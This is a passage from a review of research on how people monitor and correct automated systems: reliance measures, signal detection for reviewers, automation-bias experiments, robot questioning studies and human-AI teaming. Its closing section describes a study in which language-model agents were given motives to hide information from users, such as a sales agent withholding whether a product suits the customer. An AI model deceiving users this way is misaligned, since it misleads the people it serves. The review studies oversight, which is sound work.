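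Response time is the delay between an event and the participant's reaction to it. Wright and colleagues recorded how long participants took to answer the robot's questions and, separately, to identify passers-by. A long delay may mean the person had not noticed the event, was busy with something else, or was checking carefully. A short one may reflect skill or a habit of pressing "accurate" without looking. Comparing the times for correct and incorrect answers, as Wright and colleagues did, helps distinguish these possibilities. If wrong answers are faster, for example, people may be answering too hastily.

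### Counting reliance

Reliance is the easiest of these quantities to observe, because the computer can log every time a person accepts, checks or overrides the machine's output. The simplest score is the percentage of recommendations the person accepts, but this alone is a poor measure of the quality of oversight. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. One operator accepts exactly those 90. Another rejects ten of the right ones and accepts all ten wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but only the first catches any of the machine's mistakes.

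Researchers count how often operators accept right and wrong recommendations separately. An operator who accepts a recommendation might have made the same choice without it, so acceptance alone doesn't show the machine's influence. To isolate that influence, researchers can ask for the operator's decision first, then show the machine's recommendation and record whether the operator switches. But this makes operators think before they see the recommendation, which they may not do at work. A less artificial method is to log whether operators open the underlying data before accepting.

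Reported trust is a poor substitute for these counts. In the complacency experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored as more complacent on a questionnaire caught more of the automation's failures. But the questionnaire measured a general attitude to automation, so the result doesn't show how closely trust in a particular machine matches reliance on it.

There is good reason to expect a gap between reported trust and reliance too, since trust is only one influence on reliance. A reviewer with 400 items to clear before lunch may accept outputs they say they distrust, and a pharmacist may check every suggestion from a program they trust completely because the rules require it. Timing adds to the gap because people usually fill in a trust survey after a session and give an overall impression, but they decide whether to rely on the machine case by case. An operator can therefore report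 moderate trust after a session in which they accepted every one of the machine's errors.

Inferring trust from behaviour is just as risky, although the National Academies note that many studies define trust as reliance. They would prefer researchers to measure cooperation as well, such as whether a team member helps another even when it takes time or resources. This suits teams whose goals may conflict, but a drawback for oversight is that a very cooperative person may be slow to object.

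### Measuring team communication

When people and machines can correct each other, researchers also need to measure how they communicate. *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) reviews the main methods. The most detailed method is to transcribe everything the team says and sort each statement into categories, such as a question, an order or a correction. This can show what people talked about and why, but transcribing by hand can take more than four hours for each hour of audio, and sorting can take up to 30 minutes for each minute of talk.

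Software can do part of this work. Latent semantic analysis estimates what a passage is about from which words tend to occur together. In an experiment with three-person teams flying simulated drones, an automatic system based on this technique labelled statements only 10 to 20% less well than human coders. Another technique detects sudden changes in the pattern of a team's conversation as they happen. It does not distinguish an emergency from a routine change of plan, so a person still has to find out what the change meant.

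Network analysis maps who communicates with whom, regardless of content. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, members of successful teams shared the talking fairly evenly, while a few members dominated in unsuccessful teams. These maps can mislead if they rely on people's memories of whom they spoke to, so some researchers prefer phone and email logs. Baker and colleagues were developing a simpler tool in which, each time someone speaks, an observer clicks on the speaker and then on the intended listener. Voice analysis measures features such as pitch and loudness, which can indicate stress, but a team may also be shouting because the room is noisy.

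Baker and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies in which the quality of communication was more strongly related to team performance than its frequency. Transcripts miss anything people do by touching or clicking, as in the robot study, where participants answered by pressing buttons. For oversight, a useful log would connect each human correction with what the machine did next, because a count of messages alone would not distinguish corrections the machine followed from those it ignored.

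### Signal detection theory

Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a reviewer has to flag the harmful ones. A reviewer who flags nothing is right 98% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of oversight when harm is rare. Signal detection theory replaces it with two numbers, one for how well the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones and one for how readily they flag an action.

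Both numbers come from the hit rate H, which is the share of harmful actions the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of harmless actions the reviewer flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64.

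The theory assumes that every action gives the reviewer an impression of danger, and that the reviewer flags an action when this impression exceeds a personal threshold. Impressions vary, so those from harmless actions form one bell curve and those from harmful actions form another, higher on the scale. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the reviewer flags harmful actions no more often than harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

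Two invented reviewers check the same 1,000 actions.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Harmless actions flagged (of 980) | 49 | 2 |
| Hit rate H | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.05 | about 0.002 |
| Sensitivity d′ | about 1.90 | about 2.03 |
| Criterion c | about 0.70 | about 1.86 |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 98.2% |

For reviewer A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.90 using unrounded values. The criterion is half of 1.64 − 0.25, or about 0.70. Reviewer B has higher accuracy and a slightly higher d′, but lets 16 of the 20 harmful actions through, twice as many as A, because B's threshold is high. Under the theory, if B kept the same sensitivity but flagged harmless actions as often as A does, B would catch about 65% of the harmful actions, or 13 of the 20.

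A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better information, more training or an easier task, while one with a high threshold may only need different instructions, or a manager who does not complain about false alarms. Of A's 61 flags, 49 are false alarms that somebody has to investigate, compared with two of B's six. A has eight fewer misses than B and 47 more false alarms, so A is the better choice whenever a miss does at least six times as much harm as a false alarm.

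The measures are also unstable when harmful actions are rare. If B had caught one more harmful action, B's d′ would have risen from 2.03 to about 2.20, a bigger change than the difference between the two reviewers, so these figures are not enough to conclude that B is more discerning. If a reviewer catches all the harmful actions or none, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly before calculating. The formulas also assume that both bell curves have the same spread, which may not be true if harmful actions are more varied than harmless ones.

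### Knowing the right answer

An experimenter can calculate a hit rate, or any other measure of detection, only by knowing which actions were harmful. SAGAT similarly requires the simulator's record and an expert's judgement, and counting justified reliance requires a list of the cases in which the machine was right. Workload and trust questionnaires don't require knowing the correct answers, so they are easy to use almost anywhere, but they can't show whether anyone caught an error.

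Mistakes in the answer key can inflate the reviewers' hit rates. Suppose another ten of the 1,000 actions were harmful, but the experimenter labelled them harmless and neither reviewer flagged them. A's true hit rate would be 12 out of 30, or 40%, and B's would be about 13%, but the published figures would still be 60% and 20%. This kind of mistake is likely, because an action that looks harmless to the reviewers may well look harmless to the experimenter too.

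Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting the errors themselves, so that they know exactly what there was to find. But the hit rate then applies only to errors like the planted ones. A programmer who catches every bug an experimenter put into a piece of code may still miss the bugs a machine writes, particularly if they are too subtle for the experimenter to have invented.

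## Experiments on people monitoring automation

In most experiments on monitoring, researchers give people a machine that acts or advises, plant failures in it, and count how many the participants notice. Because the researchers decide when the machine fails, they can present the same failures to different groups and see what makes people better or worse at noticing them.

### Constant and changing reliability

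In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand. An automated system monitored for malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed low or stayed high for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

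After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose automation was always poor, so detection seems to depend on how consistent the automation is as well as how good it is.

Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They did worse when they also had other work, even though monitoring alone was the duller job. This counts against the view that people monitor badly because monitoring is dull, which was one of Bainbridge's concerns.

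### Missed events and wrong instructions

Everyone in that experiment had automation, so it could not show how well people would have done without any. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without automation in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes it in detail. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

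Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six, for example by reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was not. The experimenters had warned participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events (41%) because the aid did not announce them, which is called an error of omission. Participants without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events (3%). Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, which is called an error of commission, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

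Even so, the aid improved overall performance. The table shows the average number of correct responses; the middle row is calculated from the other two.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled well and lowered it by about 52 points on the rest. At those rates, the overall benefit would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about 20 in 100 events instead of 12. This calculation treats all events as equally important. If the events the aid got wrong had been the dangerous ones, participants would have been better off without it.

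Overconfidence in the aid did not cause these errors. Participants estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Participants who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility and had made them more accurate, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. But they answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

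### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people distribute attention. When a person has several tasks, the automated one is an obvious place to cut attention, because it usually goes well without supervision, while a neglected manual task goes wrong at once. As long as the automation works, the person gets no sign that they are monitoring it too little.

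This explains why people performed well when monitoring was their only task, since nothing else competed for their attention. It also explains omission errors, because people who rely on an aid to tell them where to look check the gauges less often. Commission errors are harder to explain this way, because a wrong instruction directs people to the gauge that contradicts it. To make the error, they must either skip the check or look without taking in the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that attention is involved in these errors too, although researchers had previously treated automation bias as one of many biases in human decision-making.

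If complacency and automation bias stem from limited attention, experience alone should not prevent them, because experts' attention is limited too. Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also report that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

### Training, reminders and a second person

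In another experiment, Skitka tested several remedies with 144 students on the same simulated flights. Some worked alone and some in pairs. During training, one group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, another learned that they must, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

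None of this significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only the training about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors, by about a third, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Telling people that they had to verify, without explaining why, made no significant difference. Parasuraman and Manzey's statement about training is therefore too strong if it means that training does nothing. But participants who were taught about the two kinds of error still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, minutes after hearing about this mistake.

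Adding a second person did not help, which is surprising because two people should have twice the chance of noticing a problem. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so both crew members had something else to attend to. With 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes more recent research on hiring with an AI tool, in which emphasising that the user was responsible for the final decision also did not help. Showing separate ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did help. Separate ratings give a reviewer something specific to disagree with, rather than only encouraging more effort as a reminder does.

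### Taking over when automation fails

A person who notices that automation has failed may then have to do the work by hand. Researchers studied this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control the person had kept while the system was working. The researchers attributed the loss to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out, and suggested that an intermediate level of automation might be best.

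A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much was automated and by how well people did, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
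|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, performance was therefore better in routine operation and worse after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Contrary to the 1995 suggestion, the analysts found no intermediate level that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

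The evidence on workload and awareness is weaker. The workload result just missed statistical significance. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Research on partly automated cars also has mixed results. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

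The analysts' most practical suggestion was that the danger increases when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. Among experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The analysts recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a manual takeover matters. The recommendation is plausible because someone who has been making the choices has less to relearn. But only two of the experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 average is based on very little evidence.

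### Checking an AI's suggestions

In recent experiments, people often approve or correct an AI's answers at a desk instead of monitoring automation in a cockpit. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the suggestions by hand, modelling the errors on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

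The researchers randomly varied three conditions. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, some workers had to correct any suggestion they rejected, and half could win a bonus for accuracy. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Workers who had to supply corrections rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this small advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between workers. The extra work appears to have raised workers' threshold for objecting without making them much better or worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

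Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make workers more careful later. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, but it was only £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, so this result is weak evidence about incentives in general. Workers who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey that fewer than half of the workers had taken. Because they could not assign attitudes at random, something else associated with a favourable view of AI may have affected accuracy.

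The kind of error made a much bigger difference. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one table the suggestion was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Both rates are below the 50% expected from random guessing. More attention would probably not have helped these workers much, because they did not know enough to judge the suggestions.

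People with relevant expertise can become much more accurate with an AI aid and still make errors because of it. BrainFacts describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. That would be a little under two scans in 100, far fewer than the errors the aid prevented.

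### Why a reliable aid can gain little from a human check

Whether a human check is worth having depends partly on its goal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals for oversight, each more demanding than the one before: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, where the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

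A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Simple arithmetic explains why a very good machine is hard to improve on. Suppose it is right in a proportion r of cases. A reviewer rejects a proportion h of its wrong answers and a proportion f of its right ones, and each rejection turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Their joint accuracy is then

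r(1 − f) + (1 − r)h

which is higher than r only if h/f is greater than r/(1 − r). For a machine that is right 80% of the time, the reviewer has to be four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% this rises to 19 times, and at 99% to 99 times. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors of a 95% accurate machine, but also rejects 5% of its right answers, reduces accuracy to about 93%.

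The students on the simulated flights came close to this limit. Their aid would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events if it could have pressed the buttons itself. With the students pressing the buttons, the score was 88.7, because they corrected between five and six of the aid's failures but missed five events that it had announced correctly.

Adding a reviewer to a very accurate system may not make the result more accurate. But a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still be worth having if wrong approvals do much more harm than wrong rejections.

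### From the laboratory to real work

These experiments can establish causes. On the simulated flights, both groups faced the same six unannounced events, but only one group had the aid, so the aid is the best explanation for why that group missed more of them. Records of real accidents can rarely support such a conclusion, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done without the machine.

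It is less clear how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the flight experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, but the experiment's participants were students who pressed buttons for course credit. Students also took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. The analysts found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but only three experiments used experts, too few to settle the question.

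The sessions are also short. Participants on the simulated flights used their aid for a little over an hour, while a professional may use the same system for years. An hour is too short for skills to fade, so these experiments cannot test Bainbridge's claim that they do.

Failures are also far more common in experiments than in most systems that people use. The flight aid failed on 12 events in 100, and most of the scored suggestions in the greenhouse gas experiment were wrong. Experimenters need frequent failures so that they have enough cases to count. People would probably become less watchful if failures were rarer, so the experiments may underestimate the problem. But a pilot whose own life is at risk has a stronger reason to check than a student in an experiment does.

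Jamieson and Skraaning have a more fundamental objection. They doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and nobody can foresee their behavior from their parts. They would prefer to study complex work directly and derive design principles from what they find. If they are right, adding more laboratory experiments to the meta-analysis would not make it a better guide to a nuclear control room. Their objection counts against using the lumberjack effect to choose a level of automation for a particular workplace, but it does not undermine the findings about attention, which concern people rather than plants.

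### When checking less is reasonable

Paying less attention to a reliable machine can be rational, although the word "complacency" implies that the person is at fault. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of failures. If a machine fails once in 1,000 items, a person has to spend 1,250 minutes checking for each failure they catch. If it fails once in 20, they spend 25 minutes. Someone who checks the more reliable machine less is allocating time sensibly, and will still miss some failures. A count of missed failures therefore cannot show that a person is complacent. An experimenter would need to work out how much checking was worthwhile and show that the person did less.

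An aid can also mislead someone who is paying full attention. Suppose one scan in ten shows a tumour, and a program flags 90% of the scans with tumours and 10% of those without. If it does not flag a scan, the chance of a tumour falls from 10% to about 1%. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow on that scan has good reason to dismiss it, and will occasionally be wrong. Calling this over-reliance suggests remedies such as training people to concentrate, which would not address the cause. Having the radiologist record a judgement before seeing the program's result might work better.

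This defence works better for missed events than for wrong instructions that participants followed. On the simulated flights, participants could catch every unannounced event only by scanning the gauges and map continuously while steering. To check an instruction, they only had to glance at a gauge they knew was accurate, and they believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. Following about two thirds of the wrong instructions therefore seems unlikely to have been the best use of their attention, although their answers had little consequence.

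Skipping a check to save a minute can be rational for the reviewer, but a missed failure may harm a patient or a passenger. An employer who sets a quota of items per hour gives reviewers more reason to skip checks, even though failures remain just as harmful.

The calculation also assumes that the person knows how often the machine fails. If its reliability falls without warning, someone who has sensibly reduced their checking will see little evidence of the drop. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) proposes a way to measure this danger, using data from people who monitored an automated inspection of smartphone screens for scratches. The method estimates how far reliability has to fall, within a given period of monitoring, before a person has a 50% chance of reporting a failure, rather than recording only when people first report one.

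## Experiments with communication in both directions

Participants in the monitoring experiments could catch a machine's errors, but their actions sent it no information. In other experiments, people can answer, correct or question the machine. Researchers call the communication in nearly all of these experiments bidirectional, even when the person's answer has no effect on the machine. What researchers can learn about correcting machines from such an experiment therefore depends on who can start an exchange, what the person can say, and whether the machine behaves differently afterwards.

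### A robot that asks whether it is right

Wright and colleagues recruited 45 people for the robot study and analysed the results of 32, aged 18 to 26. Faulty equipment caused most of the losses. Participants answered the robot's questions about people near the building and acted as lookout, pressing buttons to report people, armed people, suspicious trucks and stopped vehicles.

Everyone did one session with light traffic, in which something new appeared about every ten seconds, and one with heavy traffic, in which something appeared every five. For the 15 people in the "directive" group, an exchange ended once they had confirmed or corrected the robot's classification. For the 17 in the "nondirective" group, the robot then reported whether it agreed with them.

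Wright and colleagues describe this as a difference in communication style. They borrow the terms "directive" and "nondirective" from research on how people talk, in which directive speakers are dominant and precise and nondirective speakers are friendly and tactful. But the groups differed mainly in whether the robot replied. The nondirective group had an extra message to read each time and got feedback on its answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of style from the effects of the extra reading and the feedback.

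Neither style nor traffic affected the share of people's answers to the robot's questions that were correct. This score excluded unanswered questions, so ignoring the robot did not lower it. In light traffic, wrong answers took 3.2 seconds on average and right ones 3.8, which suggests that some people were rushing.

The groups differed more in the lookout job.

| | Directive | Nondirective |
|---|---|---|
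| People correctly identified | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| Dangerous people correctly identified | 89.5% | 82.4% |
| Time to identify a dangerous person, light traffic | 4.2 s | 4.0 s |
| Time to identify a dangerous person, heavy traffic | 4.0 s | 6.0 s |

Only the two-second difference in heavy traffic is statistically significant. Wright and colleagues thought the experiment was too small for significance tests to be informative, so they counted any difference of at least about half a standard deviation as a finding. This standard is weak because, with groups of 15 and 17, a difference that large would turn up about one time in six even if style had no effect, and they made dozens of comparisons. Their report also gives two averages, 49.4% and 60.0%, for what appears to be the same measure, the nondirective group's identification of people in heavy traffic.

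Traffic had clearer effects. In the nondirective group, the share of dangerous people correctly identified fell from 88% in light traffic to 77% in heavy traffic. False reports of stopped vehicles rose at least fourfold in both groups. Wright and colleagues conclude that task load mattered more than style, and that the nondirective group's difficulties came from having more to do in the same time.

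Wright and colleagues had expected people to lose trust in a robot that could contradict them, but they found no difference between the groups in trust, situation awareness, or how intelligent and likeable the robot seemed. The workload measures gave conflicting results. The nondirective group blinked for longer, which Wright and colleagues interpret as a sign of heavier workload. But the directive group reported more physical demand, 19 out of 100 compared with 9, although the task consisted of clicking a mouse. Wright and colleagues suggest that feedback made the nondirective group feel competent and therefore less aware of the extra effort. They proposed this after seeing the results, and no group received feedback without the extra message, so the explanation is untested.

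They advise designers that a machine can have the "final say" in an exchange "with little concern". This goes too far. A passer-by took about ten seconds to cross the scene, so taking two seconds longer to spot an armed one is a serious delay. The replies also had no effect on the simulation, so the robot could disagree with a participant but never act on the disagreement. People might have trusted it less if it had overruled them and then let an attacker into the building.

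### One-way and two-way robots compared

Wright and colleagues discuss comparing one-way with two-way communication in their introduction, but both of their groups had a two-way robot. *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) had already made that comparison with a similar simulated robot. Forty people each completed four sessions of about six minutes. In two sessions the robot only displayed information, and in the other two it also asked questions. The robot displayed either only its own reasoning or also its estimate of the participant's reasoning.

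Each session had 28 people, vehicles or events to identify. Participants missed an average of 1.15 with the questioning robot and 0.84 with the silent one. They identified 26.5 correctly with the questioning robot and 26.9 with the silent one. This drop in correct identifications occurred only when the robot displayed nothing about the participant's reasoning. Lakhmani had predicted more errors with the questioning robot, but did not find the predicted gains in situation awareness and trust.

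People nevertheless preferred the robot that asked questions. They rated it more animate, likeable and intelligent, with an average of 3.91 out of 5 for intelligence compared with 3.67. The drop in performance was small, about one extra miss in every three sessions. Some of the drop may have come from the screen layout, because each question temporarily replaced the panel that showed messages from headquarters and the robot's status.

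Participants' communication with the robot was also limited. Only the robot could start an exchange, and it asked participants to confirm their own reasoning, so they told it about themselves rather than correcting its information about the world. Lakhmani acknowledges that real two-way communication would be continuous, which was not feasible with this robot.

Later accounts of this research are more favourable than the results. Wright and colleagues write that earlier work had demonstrated the benefits of two-way over one-way communication, and cite two papers. One introduced the Dynamic SAT model and left the benefit of information from the person an open question. The other, *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance* (Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues, 2019), reports that people missed more targets with the two-way robot. The benefit it found was in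 how people felt about the robot.

### A robot that acts on the answers

In an older and much smaller study, the robot's behaviour did depend on what people told it. In *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), eight volunteers used a handheld computer to drive a real wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory. When the robot had trouble judging a situation, it sent the driver a question, such as whether it could fit through a gap. The researchers triggered some of the questions by feeding the robot false temperature readings or secretly stalling its motors. They watched and interviewed the drivers instead of scoring them.

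One question was how hot it could get before the robot should stop. A driver replied, "Okay, I'll set it really high so I won't be bothered again." A second driver also chose the highest setting to avoid interruptions, while a third raised the limit slightly and expected to hear from the robot again. The researchers had told the drivers that the robot would suggest only values it considered safe, so the high settings were less reckless than they sound. But any system with a safeguard that works by asking a person runs the risk that the person will weaken the safeguard to stop the questions.

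Battery voltage fluctuated when the robot turned on the spot, so it asked the same question about low power again and again. One driver compared the questions to spam and began to ignore them. Another grew tired of a rapid series of questions and stopped answering until the robot refused to move. Drivers absorbed in steering also missed questions, some of which expired before anyone saw them. The robot logged its questions, but the drivers rarely looked at the log. Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is a limited resource, and that people stop collaborating if a robot uses too much of it.

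Drivers could also question the robot, but only about how it was, how the current command was going, or the system's status. None spent much time on this. Wright and colleagues later wrote that all the participants declined to start an exchange, which overstates the result, because one driver started exchanges more than once. Several drivers explained that they could already see from the screen whether a command had succeeded. Another said, "I expected that anything important would be asked by the robot."

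Fong and colleagues suggested that such a system may need only commands from the person and questions from the robot. Their evidence is weak because people have little reason to ask questions that the screen already answers, and the drivers had no way to ask why the robot had stopped or what it had failed to detect. The suggestion is also risky for oversight because a robot can ask for help only with problems it detects, so a driver who waits for its questions will not hear about the others. In the same way, the students on the simulated flights missed events that their aid did not announce.

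### Transparency and tone

Several experiments changed what a machine displayed or how it phrased its messages. In 2016, Selkowitz and colleagues compared versions of a simulated robot that worked with an infantry squad. Wright and colleagues report that participants found the robot more trustworthy and more human-like when it displayed its uncertainty and predicted outcomes as well as its current understanding and reasoning. Greater transparency also improved participants' situation awareness. Participants could not reply to the robot. Because the robot was equally reliable in every version, the increase in trust does not show that their trust was better calibrated.

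In the experiment reported in *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, transparency made no difference to the performance of 288 human–machine pairs. Participants worked separately from the machine, with it or against it, under four levels of workload. Lakhmani's second panel, which showed the robot's estimate of the participant's reasoning, likewise had no significant effect of its own on accuracy, speed, awareness or trust.

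The same tone can affect people from different cultures in opposite ways. Wright and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Rau and colleagues in which a robot made suggestions either implicitly or explicitly. Chinese participants were more likely to accept the implicit suggestions and found the implicit robot more likeable, credible and trustworthy. German participants rated the implicit robot much lower than the explicit one and were less likely to follow its suggestions.

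Wright and colleagues take this as a reason to match a machine's style to its user's preference, which they expect to make interaction more efficient. But users would probably also accept more bad advice from a robot that phrases it the way they prefer. None of these experiments tested whether a preferred style makes people more willing to object.

### Results across human-autonomy teams

O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* presents a review of 76 experiments and other empirical studies in which people and software agents worked as a team. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020), a record of the same review, lists six kinds of influence that the studies examined: communication, the agent's characteristics, the team's composition, the task, differences between individuals, and training.

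Seventy of the studies measured performance, 39 measured workload, 24 trust, 23 situation awareness and 15 coordination. Six measured whether team members had a shared understanding of the work. O'Neill's list of common outcomes does not include how often people corrected the agent or whether the agent improved after being corrected.

Teams with an agent tended to do worse than all-human teams. More autonomous agents tended to produce better results, but agents were no more useful on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Training people and agents to work as a team helped consistently. Better communication helped more consistently than more frequent communication, which fits Lakhmani's finding that extra questions from a robot did not improve the work.

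Part of the gap between mixed and all-human teams came from how the agents communicated. In a series of experiments, teams of three flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. In some teams, software filled one of the roles and exchanged typed messages with the others. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* describes one such experiment, in which communication was more rigid with the software than in all-human teams. The mixed teams did worse when they met unexpected obstacles. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, attributes this kind of difficulty to agents that do not anticipate what their teammates need.

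The best teams in that research were entirely human and had an expert in one of the roles. O'Neill reports that they kept to a routine or departed from it as the situation required. The agents mostly reacted to requests or followed preprogrammed steps. These agents predate today's language models, which may be less rigid, but a model that converses fluently may still not provide information unprompted at the right moment.

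Later research complicates two of the review's conclusions. O'Neill found that interdependence, meaning how much team members need one another to do the work, led to positive outcomes. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* reports an experiment in which a person and a virtual robot rescued victims together. In one version they had two drop-off zones with four victims each, and in the other they shared a single zone for all eight. The more interdependent version reduced trust, reliance and team performance and raised workload, but increased situation awareness. A designer who mainly wants a fast rescue would avoid this arrangement, but might accept the slower work if the person needs that awareness to notice the robot's mistakes.

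*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of human-AI teaming, concludes that whether more autonomy helps or harms depends on how people and machines share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether the person can stay aware of what is happening. This is closer to the results on the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helped until the automation failed.

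O'Neill acknowledges that the evidence comes almost entirely from laboratories, where students who had not worked together before did simulated tasks with little at stake, and that studies did not always establish whether people regarded the agent as a teammate. Chung, Holder and colleagues, in *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming*, counted only 25 test environments in 68 studies, so a peculiarity of one simulated task can affect several results.

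The review also included only teams that worked towards a common goal, so its 76 studies cannot show how people deal with a machine whose goals differ from theirs.

### Language models with partly different goals

For *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 290 people in the United States to hold typed conversations with language-model agents. Each conversation could last up to 20 turns, and participants could write whatever they liked.

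Some participants played a job candidate who negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In one version, the manager lost a point for every point the candidate gained. In another, the candidate cared less about the date, so both sides could gain from a trade. For example, a salary of $110,000 and a start on 1 June gave the candidate 3,800 points and the manager 3,000, while $115,000 and a start on 1 August gave the candidate 4,500 and the manager 3,900. To find this trade, each side had to learn something about what the other wanted, although both had a reason to exaggerate.

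Other participants dealt with an AI that had a motive to hide information. In one case, the AI was a sales agent that stood to gain by not revealing whether a product suited the customer. In another, it represented a health organisation and had a motive to play down travel restrictions to prevent panic.

The researchers varied five characteristics of the AI: its warmth, its expertise, how readily it adapted, how well it inferred what the user was thinking, and its transparency. A transparent AI occasionally showed the user some of its internal reasoning. In the standard version all five were high, and each of the other versions lowered one. The researchers also ran 2,000 conversations in which the language model GPT-4o played both the AI and the human, with the simulated human's personality set in advance.

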